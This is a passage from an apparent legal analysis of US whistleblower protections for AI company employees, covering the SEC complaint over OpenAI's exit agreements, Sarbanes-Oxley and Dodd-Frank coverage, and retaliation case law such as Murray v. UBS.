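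The SEC order closest to OpenAI's non-disparagement clause is probably one from 2016 against NeuStar, a technology company whose severance agreements barred former employees from disparaging it to regulators, expressly including the SEC. OpenAI's release forbade disparaging statements "to any third party" that were reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Read alone, the clause could cover a report of fraud to the SEC, since such a report is bound to be disparaging. But the same paragraph exempts "protected rights" that an employee cannot waive, and paragraph 5 allows reports to agencies, so on this wording the match with NeuStar is weak. It would be much stronger if the agreements given to the SEC had no such exceptions.

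**Prior consent.** As the lawyers describe it, this allegation very closely resembles the KBR and D. E. Shaw cases. The release required former employees to get written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing any "proprietary information". The term included policies, operational procedures and practices, so it would cover the records of a skipped safety test. OpenAI can again cite the carve-out in paragraph 5, but it applies only to the release, which also states that the confidentiality agreement the employee signed on joining remains in force and "unaffected". If that earlier agreement had no exception for the SEC, the carve-out would not have supplied one. The problem would then be close to the one in D. E. Shaw, where a new permission did not change an old contract.

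**Secrecy about the agreement.** The lawyers compared OpenAI's secrecy requirement to the one in the J.P. Morgan order of January 2024. J.P. Morgan's clients had to keep secret their settlement and the facts about their accounts, which could include evidence of wrongdoing. The secrecy paragraph in OpenAI's release covered only the agreement's terms and the amount paid. Employees could discuss these with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family, but were liable if any of those people told someone else. This is the weakest of the four comparisons, and it depends on the others because the allegation is that the secrecy hid agreements that were themselves unlawful. The secrecy paragraph would matter if an employee believed it barred her from showing the SEC the contract.

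In challenging the award waiver, the lawyers cited BlueLinx and Health Net, among others, and the SEC has since penalised similar clauses at eight more companies, including Foot Locker. These precedents support the challenge, although no court has tested them. It is less clear whether the published wording covered SEC awards. The employee waived any monetary recovery "should any governmental agency or other third party pursue any claims on Employee's behalf". That fits a discrimination case better than an SEC case, so OpenAI could argue that the clause never covered awards. The SEC could reply that an ordinary reader would not notice the difference. It could also point to its objection to Health Net's later wording, which did not mention whistleblower awards either.

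The release also contains a notice clause that is not on the law firm's list. It required an employee who received an order from a court or government agency to promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department in writing. The SEC penalised Activision for a similar but broader clause, which also covered requests for information. An SEC subpoena would probably count as an order, so a former employee who followed OpenAI's clause would be telling the company that the SEC was interested in both it and her.

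The four allegations, as summarised, describe conduct that the SEC has repeatedly treated as unlawful. The one public agreement only partly supports them. The public record does not include the full wording of the agreements in the complaint, the number of people who signed each version or the dates when OpenAI used them, and any of these could decide the case. The lawyers' confidence that the agreements were illegal also deserves some caution, because their clients might earn an award.

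### Harsh terms outside the SEC rule

Rule 21F-17(a) applies to exit terms only so far as they discourage someone from communicating with the SEC, so the terms that caused most of the anger in May 2024 mostly did not violate it. The rule does not otherwise forbid a company to demand employees' lifelong silence towards journalists and the public, give them only seven days to sign, or make them sign to keep vested equity. Other law may limit these practices. For example, a court might refuse to enforce a promise that an employee made only to keep what she already owned.

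The release of legal claims similarly did not forbid anyone to contact the government, although its wording sounds like a ban on reporting. Employees promised not to sue OpenAI over past treatment and gave up claims for "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except for claims that the law does not allow people to waive.

The equity terms could still strengthen a case about the other clauses. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved a breach of the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, it could recover the equity as well as its legal costs. If the researcher from the skipped-test example had signed this release and wanted to tell the SEC that her company had lied to investors about the test, paragraph 5 would probably protect her. But if she misread it, she might stay silent for fear of losing most of her wealth. Paragraph 5 would not protect her if she told a newspaper instead.

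### What the complainants asked the SEC to do

The lawyers asked the SEC to take four steps:

- require OpenAI to hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement
- require it to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC
- fine it for every improper agreement
- direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past actions had created

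KBR's settlement is a clear precedent for the request to notify employees. The lawyers also cited the KBR case to argue that OpenAI's reforms should not end the matter, since the SEC had penalised KBR even though it agreed to change its wording.

Fining OpenAI for each agreement would be less usual, because the SEC generally announces one total. The number of agreements could also determine whether the sanctions passed the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. At Foot Locker's later rate, passing it would have taken more than 1,000 improper agreements. The request to correct the company's culture is the hardest to connect to the rule, because the rule forbids particular actions.

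Luskin (2024), who worked for the complainants' law firm, describes the requests more broadly in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. According to Luskin, the firm wanted the SEC to act against AI companies generally and to pay awards to people who report illegal agreements.

The letter to Gensler also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the lawyers read as requiring agencies to reduce the technology's risks. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the allegations do not depend on it, because Rule 21F-17(a) applies to companies in any industry. For the same reason, the lawyers' argument that AI might threaten humanity could persuade the SEC to prioritize the case, but it does not affect whether the clauses are unlawful.

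### OpenAI's answer and Grassley's questions

In response, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post, in a statement that Legal Dive reproduces, that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not address consent, secrecy or awards. OpenAI had not yet published the policy, so outsiders could not compare it with the contracts.

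On 1 August Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. He now asked three questions and requested answers by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and if so, what did the new versions say?
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each disclosure?
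3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had each one ended?

The question about employees' requests was well chosen, because it would show how a consent clause worked in practice. If OpenAI had refused a request, that would be strong evidence that it had impeded a report. If no employee had made a request, the result would be ambiguous, because employees might have known they did not need permission or might have been afraid to ask.

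Grassley also cited a Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. That allegation resembles the skipped-test example, and it shows why the agreements mattered to people worried about safety.

Grassley was then in the Senate minority, and his letter was a request, not a subpoena. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered his three questions. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote separately to Altman to ask about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules. They wanted the information to help them decide whether "federal intervention may be necessary".

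### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published a three-page version of its policy in October 2024. OpenAI (2024) stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns or giving documents to the SEC or any other agency that enforces the law. This was clearer than the carve-out in the exit release because it named the SEC. But the policy covered AI safety concerns only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. The company handled complaints about its business and product decisions separately, by referring them to the responsible teams.

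A 13-page version followed in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General, without notifying the company first. Staff can now also raise an AI safety concern internally when nobody has broken a rule. One example is failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on testing for severe risks, so a researcher who discovered a skipped test could report it under that category.

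For anyone who relies on the policy, the new wording addresses both the alleged requirement for prior consent and the notice problem. The policy's section on outside reporting does not mention whistleblower awards. The outside authorities in that section are all government bodies, which excludes journalists and nonprofit evaluators such as METR. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

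In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, though most of the others had published no such policy. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judged that the revision at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived.

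AIWI's main reservation is that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require. US technology companies usually state in their contracts that employment is at will, which can override a promise in a policy. A policy also does not change agreements that people signed earlier, just as D. E. Shaw's email to its staff did not change theirs. OpenAI would be safer if it had also amended its existing confidentiality agreements or written to everyone bound by them. The May 2024 memo to former staff did something similar for non-disparagement.

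### What is known of the SEC's response

In July 2024 an SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on "the existence or nonexistence of a possible whistleblower submission". That is the SEC's latest known public statement about the complaint. Debevoise's account of the Foot Locker settlement implies that the SEC announced no similar settlement with OpenAI between January 2025 and May 2026.

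The SEC's silence does not show whether it investigated, because it normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without telling the public. It may have decided not to open a case, opened one and dropped it after OpenAI changed its exit documents, or still have one open. The time limit on penalties makes the oldest agreements harder to punish each year.

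## Which employers and which reports the federal retaliation laws cover

Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank each let an employee bring her own claim against a company that punishes her for a report, without waiting for the SEC to act. She must have reported a suspected fraud or other securities violation, not only a danger. The two laws cover different employers and protect reports to different recipients, and some employees fall outside both.

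### Sarbanes-Oxley: public companies and three kinds of recipient

Section 806, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1514A* (2022), applies to two overlapping groups of companies. The first is companies with a class of securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, which includes every company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange. The second is companies that must file reports under section 15(d), usually because they have sold shares or bonds to the public.

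The section also covers any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information appears in such a company's consolidated accounts. Congress added that language in 2010, after some tribunals had rejected claims by employees of subsidiaries. Google DeepMind's US staff can rely on the Act because its parent, Alphabet, is a public company. Officers and employees of a covered company can also be liable, so Attaullah Baig could sue three Meta executives as well as Meta.

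An employee can make a protected report to:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency
- a member or committee of Congress
- a "person with supervisory authority over the employee", or someone else working for the employer who has the authority to investigate or stop misconduct

A report to a manager or the compliance department is therefore enough, but a complaint to a colleague with no such authority is not. Many technology companies discuss safety in large internal chat channels. It is less clear whether a message there counts, because managers may be in the channel without the message being addressed to them.

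### Digital Realty and the meaning of "whistleblower"

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any "employer", public or private, but it protects only a "whistleblower". The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", as SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains.

Paul Somers was a vice president of Digital Realty Trust, a public company that owns data centres, from 2010 to 2014. The company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not gone to the SEC, and he did not file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180-day limit, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers (2018)*. His remaining option was a retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank.

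Somers reasonably argued that protecting only people who had gone to the SEC would leave one clause of Dodd-Frank with almost no effect. That clause forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects, which include reports to a manager. The SEC agreed with him, and its 2011 rule protected internal reports. Federal appeals courts had disagreed with one another on the question.

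The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 in February 2018. Justice Ginsburg's opinion began with the definition, which Congress had applied to the whole section, not only to awards. Elsewhere in Dodd-Frank, Congress had protected employees of consumer finance companies who reported only to their employer, so it could have written a broader law here too. The Court also relied on the Act's purpose. Covington's *In Digital Realty the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) notes the Court's view that the "core objective" was to get people to tell the SEC about violations, a purpose that protecting internal reports would not directly serve.

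The Court identified situations in which the disputed clause has an effect. If an employee reports to both the SEC and her manager, and the company fires her for telling the manager, the clause protects her even if the company never knew about the SEC report. Lawyers and auditors, who often have to raise problems internally first, get the same protection once they also report to the SEC.

The justices disagreed only about method. In a separate opinion by Justice Thomas, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, three of them declined to join all of Ginsburg's reasoning because they objected to using a Senate report as evidence of the law's purpose. All nine agreed on the text, so only Congress is likely to change the result.

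The SEC rewrote its rule in 2020 to match the decision. To be protected, an employee must now give the SEC information in writing before the retaliation happens, so a phone call is not enough. She does not have to qualify for an award.

### The gap at private companies

Somers lost partly because he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. An employee of a private company who reports only internally, as he did, ordinarily has no Sarbanes-Oxley claim at all. If the researcher in the skipped-test example tells her manager that the company lied to investors about the test, and the company fires her the next morning, Sarbanes-Oxley does not ordinarily cover her employer, and Dodd-Frank does not cover her report because she did not make it to the SEC. She could still write to the SEC after she was fired and might eventually receive an award, but Dodd-Frank would not protect her against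 the earlier dismissal.

She would do no better by going to Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a public company's employee who takes evidence of fraud to a senator, but a private company's employee who does the same is not protected by Dodd-Frank, which requires a report to the SEC. The AI employees who have approached Senator Grassley's office may therefore have had very different protection depending on whether their employer was public or private.

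Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) pointed out that the ruling could encourage employees to skip internal reporting and go directly to the SEC. An employee of a private company who suspects fraud is clearly safer writing to the SEC first. This is a problem for AI companies, which might prefer to learn about a skipped test while they still have time to run it.

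The award rules give an employee who reports internally first 120 days to report to the SEC, but this period protects only her claim to an award. If her company fires her on day 60 and she has not yet written to the SEC, she has no Dodd-Frank claim for the dismissal.

Even writing to the SEC first may not fully protect her. The clause on internal reports applies to disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley or other securities law requires or protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley generally does not protect internal reports at a private company. Her employer could argue that it did not know about the SEC report and fired her for complaining to her manager, which none of the listed laws forbids. The Supreme Court did not have to consider this argument because Digital Realty was a public company.

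There is a case for treating private companies differently, but it is weaker for the largest AI companies. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after frauds at Enron and WorldCom cost ordinary shareholders their savings, while investors in private companies are mostly funds and wealthy people who can demand information before they invest. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 alone, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), and a fraud on that scale would cost investors more than a fraud at most listed companies could.

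### What Lawson may mean for AI companies and testing firms

Sarbanes-Oxley may still cover a private company that works for a public one. Section 806 forbids retaliation by any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a public company, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court decided whose employees this provision protects.

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds file public reports but, like most mutual funds, have no employees. Lawson complained that the funds' expenses appeared too high because of how her employer calculated costs, and Zang complained about errors in a draft registration statement. Their employers argued that the section protects only a public company's own staff, for example from retaliation by an outsider the company hires to carry out dismissals.

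The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, gives investment advisers, law firms and accounting firms as examples of contractors whose employees the section protects. Ginsburg, who wrote this opinion too, reasoned that a ban on contractors firing "an employee" naturally refers to their own employees, since contractors rarely have the power to fire anyone else's. Enron's outside accountants and lawyers had also been in a position to see its fraud, and Congress had wanted such people to speak up. Congress had also modelled the section on an aviation safety law that already protected contractors' employees.

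Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that this reading would let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company, if the parent fired him for reporting a suspected online fraud by the family's teenager. The majority saw little sign of such lawsuits. It mentioned possible limits, such as requiring the report to relate to the contractor's work for the public company, but adopted none because Lawson and Zang's "mainstream" claim would meet any of them.

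That unresolved limit matters most to AI companies, since nearly all of them sell to public companies. Three reports by employees of a private AI developer show where it might fall:

- An engineer tells her manager that a listed customer is assuring its shareholders that the developer's model passed tests it actually failed. She probably has a good argument under *Lawson*, because her employer's work for the customer gave her evidence of a fraud on public shareholders.
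- She reports that her employer is cheating the listed customer by billing for tests it never ran. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a similar claim by a man who said his employer had overcharged the drug company Merck. The judge did not think *Lawson* extended to frauds by a contractor against its public customer.
- She reports that her employer lied to its own private investors about a skipped test. The listed customer has nothing to do with the fraud, and *Lawson* probably does not help her.

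The researcher in the skipped-test example made the last kind of report, so her employer's public customers are unlikely to bring her within Sarbanes-Oxley.

An employee of an outside testing firm is in a better position. If a public AI company hires the firm to evaluate a model, and she tells her supervisor that the company's published report misstates the results to investors, she resembles the accountants Congress had in mind. The comparison is weaker if a nonprofit tests the model without pay or a contract, because the nonprofit may not be a contractor.

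Some courts have read the section narrowly. The U.S. Department of Labor's case digest, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, describes *Brady v. Calyon Securities*, a 2005 case in which the court refused to treat private investment firms as "agents" merely because they had done some work for public companies. *Lawson* undermines part of that court's reasoning, but a court could still be reluctant to cover every private firm that has a public client.

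An OpenAI employee could also argue that the Act covers OpenAI as an "affiliate whose financial information is included" in Microsoft's consolidated accounts. Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI and includes its share of OpenAI's results in those accounts, though it does not combine the two companies' accounts line by line. The statute's words allow this reading, but Congress added them mainly to stop public companies from avoiding the Act through subsidiaries, so relying on this argument would be risky.

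### When a stock-market listing closes the gap

A company that lists on a stock exchange comes within section 806 when the SEC declares its registration statement effective. This statement describes the business and its risks to investors. The company usually submits a confidential draft first and files a public version months later, both before section 806 applies. The duty to report under section 15(d) begins when the statement becomes effective, and registration of the shares under section 12 normally takes effect at the same time. Trading usually starts the next day.

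Sarbanes-Oxley's general definition of an "issuer" confirms that filing a registration statement is not enough to bring a company under Section 806. The definition includes companies whose registration statements are still pending, but Section 806 does not use that term and leaves those companies out.

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's registration statement took effect on 11 June 2026, and the company expected trading to begin the next day, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Act has therefore covered xAI's US staff since June, as employees of either a public company or its subsidiary.

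Anthropic (2026) announced that its own registration statement had taken effect on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares were due to start trading. An employee whom Anthropic dismissed on 17 November for telling her manager about a fraud would have no claim under either law, but one dismissed on 19 November for the same report could use Sarbanes-Oxley.

The law is less clear when an employee reports before the effective date and the company retaliates after it. The section forbids a covered company from punishing an employee for "any lawful act" of reporting, and it does not require the company to have been public when she reported. She should probably win on this point, though the company could argue that her report was not protected when she made it.

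OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 without deciding when to list, according to ECNS's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). It said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", in a statement quoted in Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. It had not listed by 1 December, when EconoTimes reported the delay to 2027. The draft does not make OpenAI a reporting company, so for now the federal retaliation laws generally do not protect an OpenAI employee who tells only her manager about a fraud.

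The delay leaves employees less protected while their company prepares to list, when it has to describe its safety practices to the public and its own staff are best placed to notice a false statement in the draft. An OpenAI researcher who reports such a statement to her manager has less protection than an Anthropic researcher who reports the same error in an annual report.

A company can also become a reporting company without listing. It generally has to register its shares once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not *accredited investors* (wealthy people and institutions). But since 2012, most employees who received their shares as pay have not counted towards those limits, which helps companies with thousands of employee shareholders stay private. Selling registered bonds to the public also creates a reporting duty. Exame reports that OpenAI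 plans to borrow in the debt markets, but large companies often sell bonds privately to institutions, which does not create that duty.

### Journalists, safety groups and other governments

Section 806 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, and the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington State refused to add them in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, for breaking its policy on contact with the media after they spoke to a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter about weaknesses in the company's computer controls.

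The auditors relied on section 806's protection for an employee who "causes" information to reach a federal agency or Congress. They argued that telling a reporter could do this because officials read newspapers. The court replied that almost anyone might pass information on to an official, so the auditors' reading would make the law's list of recipients meaningless. It contrasted section 806 with the law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of certain kinds of information and so can cover disclosures to the press.

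The decision's reading of the text is convincing, but it leaves out disclosures to the press, which have sometimes been effective. Frances Haugen's disclosures drew attention largely because a newspaper published them. An employee who goes to a newspaper as she did can protect part of what she does by writing to the SEC first. Her employer may not punish her for that report, but it can claim that it fired her for talking to the newspaper.

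The same reasoning excludes most outside safety groups. An evaluator such as METR is not a federal agency, and a researcher who sends it evidence on her own initiative has not made a protected report. She might have an argument if her employer had hired the evaluator to look for misconduct, since the section covers reports to people "working for the employer" who have authority to investigate. An evaluator hired only to measure what a model can do probably lacks that authority.

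Because the list refers to a "Federal" agency, section 806 does not protect reports to foreign agencies, such as the European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute, or to a state attorney general, although state law may protect the latter. It may not cover reports to some federal offices either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. A company could therefore argue that the Center is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement body.

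Dodd-Frank is stricter still, because it requires a report to the SEC. The table below assumes that the employee works in the United States, reasonably believes she is reporting securities fraud, and suffers retaliation for the report shown.

| Employer | Report | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public company or its consolidated subsidiary | To a manager only | Yes | No |
| Public company or its consolidated subsidiary | To the SEC, in writing | Yes | Yes |
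| Public company or its consolidated subsidiary | To the press only | No | No |
| Private company | To a manager only | No | No |
| Private company | To the SEC, in writing | No | Yes |
| Private company | To the press only | No | No |
| Private contractor of a public company | To a manager only | Probably, if the fraud is the public company's | No |
| Private contractor of a public company | To the SEC, in writing | Probably, if the fraud is the public company's | Yes |
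| Private contractor of a public company | To the press only | No | No |

### Employees who work abroad

Courts presume that a US statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and they have found no such indication in either retaliation law. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), an appeals court rejected a Sarbanes-Oxley claim by an Argentine who worked for the company's subsidiaries in South America. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a Sarbanes-Oxley claim by Christopher Garvey, a Morgan Stanley lawyer in Hong Kong, although he was a US citizen. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a third court applied the same limit to Dodd-Frank, even though Siemens had shares listed in New York.

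For work abroad, coverage probably depends most on the employee's usual workplace. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board took that approach to Sarbanes-Oxley in *Perez v. Citigroup* (2019). A researcher based in San Francisco who spends a month in her company's London office should therefore keep her protection, but she may lose it if she moves there permanently.

Whistleblower awards do not have this limit. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a person living abroad. An employee in London who sends the SEC a tip can therefore earn an award but have no US remedy if her employer fires her for it.

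The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a worker who tells her employer that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, if she reasonably believes this and that reporting it is in the public interest. A Google DeepMind researcher in London can therefore be protected if she reports a dangerous model to her manager, while a colleague in California who makes the same report must connect it to a fraud to be protected under Sarbanes-Oxley.

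## How a retaliation claim is proved and what it pays

To win a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation case, an employee must prove four things, and her employer can still defeat the claim by proving a fifth. Most of the recent law on what each side must prove comes from Trevor Murray's 14-year case against the Swiss bank UBS.

### The four elements and the employer's defence

Murray wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages for UBS's clients. SEC regulations required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012 that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports in favour of their business. UBS fired him in February 2012.

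The Supreme Court of the United States' *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) lists the elements as the trial judge gave them to the jury:

1. Murray made a protected report.
2. UBS knew about it.
3. UBS took an adverse action against him.
4. The report was a contributing factor in that action.

An employee must show that each element of a retaliation claim is more likely true than not. The first element, that the report was legally protected, depends on what the employee reported, to whom, and whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

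Knowledge of the report can be difficult to prove in a large company, because the executive who approves a dismissal may never have heard of it. Murray's jury asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had influenced it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his reports had affected the decision because of them. A manager who recommends a dismissal because of a report can therefore make the company liable, even if the person who approves it doesn't know about the report. Anonymous reporting makes retaliation less likely, but if the company guesses who sent the tip and retaliates, the employee has to prove that it guessed.

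An adverse action can be a dismissal, demotion, suspension, threat or harassment, or any other discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment". In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a $30,000 award to Anthony Menendez, an accountant whose company had told his colleagues that he was behind an SEC inquiry but had not fired him. A company's refusal to let a former employee sell her shares is less certain to count as an adverse action, since she no longer has any terms of employment with it.

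If the employee proves all four elements, the company can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the report. It must show this by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than the employee has to meet. The company must prove that it would in fact have fired her for another reason, not only that it had a good enough reason to do so.

### Murray and retaliatory intent

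UBS told the jury it had cut Murray's job because of difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London. The jury found for Murray. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not required Murray to prove "retaliatory intent".

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It found that section 806 does not require retaliatory intent, which it understood to mean something like hostility. An employer discriminates against a whistleblower if it treats her worse because of her report, even without hostility toward her. The Court gave the example of an employer that moves an employee because it thinks he might be happier in a job without SEC reporting duties. By the same reasoning, a public AI company could break the law by moving a researcher out of safety testing after she reports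 a fraud, even if her manager wants to spare her further stress.

UBS objected that innocent companies would lose cases. It gave the example of an employee whose report causes her only client to leave, so the company eliminates her job because she has no work. The Court answered that the company would win at the second stage if it would also have dismissed her had the client left for another reason. This test protects companies less than most discrimination laws do, and the Court held that Congress intended this.

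Justice Alito, joined by Justice Barrett, agreed but added that the employee must still show that her report was one of the reasons for the decision. UBS relied on this when the case went back to the Second Circuit.

### What counts as contributing

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit set the verdict aside again, by two votes to one, because the jury instruction was too broad. The trial judge had told the jury that a report is a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. Under that wording, a juror might think it enough that whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired, or that the report affected how the company went about the dismissal, for example by leading it to consult a lawyer first. The majority held that a report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

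Judge Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would read the instruction in either of these ways, and pointed out that the jury's question was about who decided to fire Murray. Her view of what this jury probably understood is more convincing, but the majority has the stronger argument on the law, since a report that had no part in causing a dismissal can hardly have contributed to it. The trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so the majority would not assume that the wording made no difference. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the ruling meant UBS did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills.

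Murray went back to the Supreme Court. His lawyers argued in *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) that eight other federal appeals courts and the Labor Department use the "tends to affect" definition. UBS called the difference "pure semantics", and it probably is when a manager fires an employee out of anger at her report. The definition matters more when a report leads to a dismissal indirectly. Suppose a researcher's report persuades her company to cancel a product, and the company then dissolves her team. Under the broader definition, her report contributed to the loss of her job, so the company would have to prove that it would have dissolved the team anyway. Under UBS's reading, she would lose at the first stage unless she showed that the report was one of the company's reasons.

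The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, which leaves the disagreement in place without endorsing either side (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The trial judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Law360, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*), but the parties reached a settlement in principle the next month (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

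The result depends partly on where an AI employee works. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reaffirmed the broader definition in *Parker v. BNSF Railway* (2025), after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Murray*. A researcher in San Francisco therefore faces a slightly easier test than one in New York.

### Timing, changing reasons and unequal treatment

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a concern, so employees usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Judge Harris (2025) considered several kinds of such evidence for the Fourth Circuit in *Wilbert Finley v. Kraft Heinz Inc*. The case arose under a food safety law that uses the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley.

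Finley was a production manager at a bacon plant in South Carolina, where he repeatedly complained about leaking packages and bone fragments. He complained again on 12 March 2020. Kraft Heinz suspended him on 24 March and fired him two days later. The company said he had lied to its human resources department on 24 March, during an inquiry into why a worker it had meant to dismiss was still coming to work. It said Finley had claimed to have walked her out of the building, but he denied saying so.

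**Timing.** The Fourth Circuit held that a short gap between a report and a dismissal is usually enough to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The trial court thought the inquiry had broken that connection, but the Fourth Circuit disagreed and sent the case back because Kraft Heinz had not shown that Finley's complaints played no part. The law firm Parker Poe expects the reasoning to affect employers in all whistleblower cases (*Fourth Circuit Holds That Intervening Events Do Not Erase Retaliation Claims*, 2025). Timing can mislead, though, because an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work may hurry to make a report first.

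The Second Circuit noted in a footnote that the law for federal civil servants, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, expressly lets them prove a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. Murray's lawyers read this as a ruling that the same evidence is not enough under Sarbanes-Oxley. UBS replied that the court had mentioned the point only once. An employee in New York should probably not rely on timing alone.

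A company weakens its defense if it first blames poor performance and later a breach of confidentiality, because one of those reasons may be invented. Finley argued that Kraft Heinz's explanation had shifted, but the trial court thought every version came down to the same reason, dishonesty. An earlier good review can also cast doubt on a company's explanation. Murray's supervisor gave him a very strong review only a couple of months before recommending that UBS remove him.

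**Unequal treatment.** Finley also pointed out that Kraft Heinz had not disciplined Bobby Clark, the worker's direct supervisor, who was responsible for dismissing her. The company answered that it believed only Finley had lied. It also had figures showing that it had fired seven managers for dishonesty and 93 hourly workers for falsification in the previous three years. Such records are the best evidence an employer can offer, if the earlier offences were similar.

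### Dismissal for mishandling confidential material

AI companies have strict rules on confidential information, and an employee may break one while gathering evidence of fraud. Her report is still protected, but the company can cite the breach as its reason for firing her. OpenAI cited this kind of breach when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

Suppose the company in the skipped-test example has since listed on a stock exchange. The researcher emails the testing records to her personal account and tells her manager that the company has lied to investors about the test. A week later the company fires her for sending the email.

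The Supreme Court's approach in *Murray* is to change one fact and see whether the outcome changes. Here, the comparison is with a colleague who emailed himself the same records to work on at the weekend but never reported anything. If the company would only have warned him, it loses. If it has consistently fired people for this, it has a good defence, even if the whistleblower's manager was also glad to see her go. A company that has never enforced its severe written policy is in a weak position.

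*Murray* does not settle what happens if the company found the email only because her report led it to search her account. The Court cited an earlier decision in which the question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had it learned the contents of a disclosure by other means. Under that approach, the company could argue that it would have fired her if a routine security check had found the email. She could reply that no routine check would have found it, so without her report she would still have her job.

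The company cannot use the same defence if the only "breach" was the protected report itself. For example, if she gave the records to her manager, who was already entitled to see them, and the company fired her for "disclosing" them, it would be firing her for making the report.

### Taking documents

Section 806 protects "lawful" acts, and courts have limited which documents whistleblowers may take. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not permit employees to steal documents. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a False Claims Act case, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who had copied tens of thousands of pages with little attempt to select what she needed.

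The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board was more sympathetic in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011). Matthew Vannoy had sent himself company files, including other employees' Social Security numbers, while preparing a report to the tax authorities. The board noted that Congress had created award programmes to obtain this kind of inside information and sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had acted lawfully.

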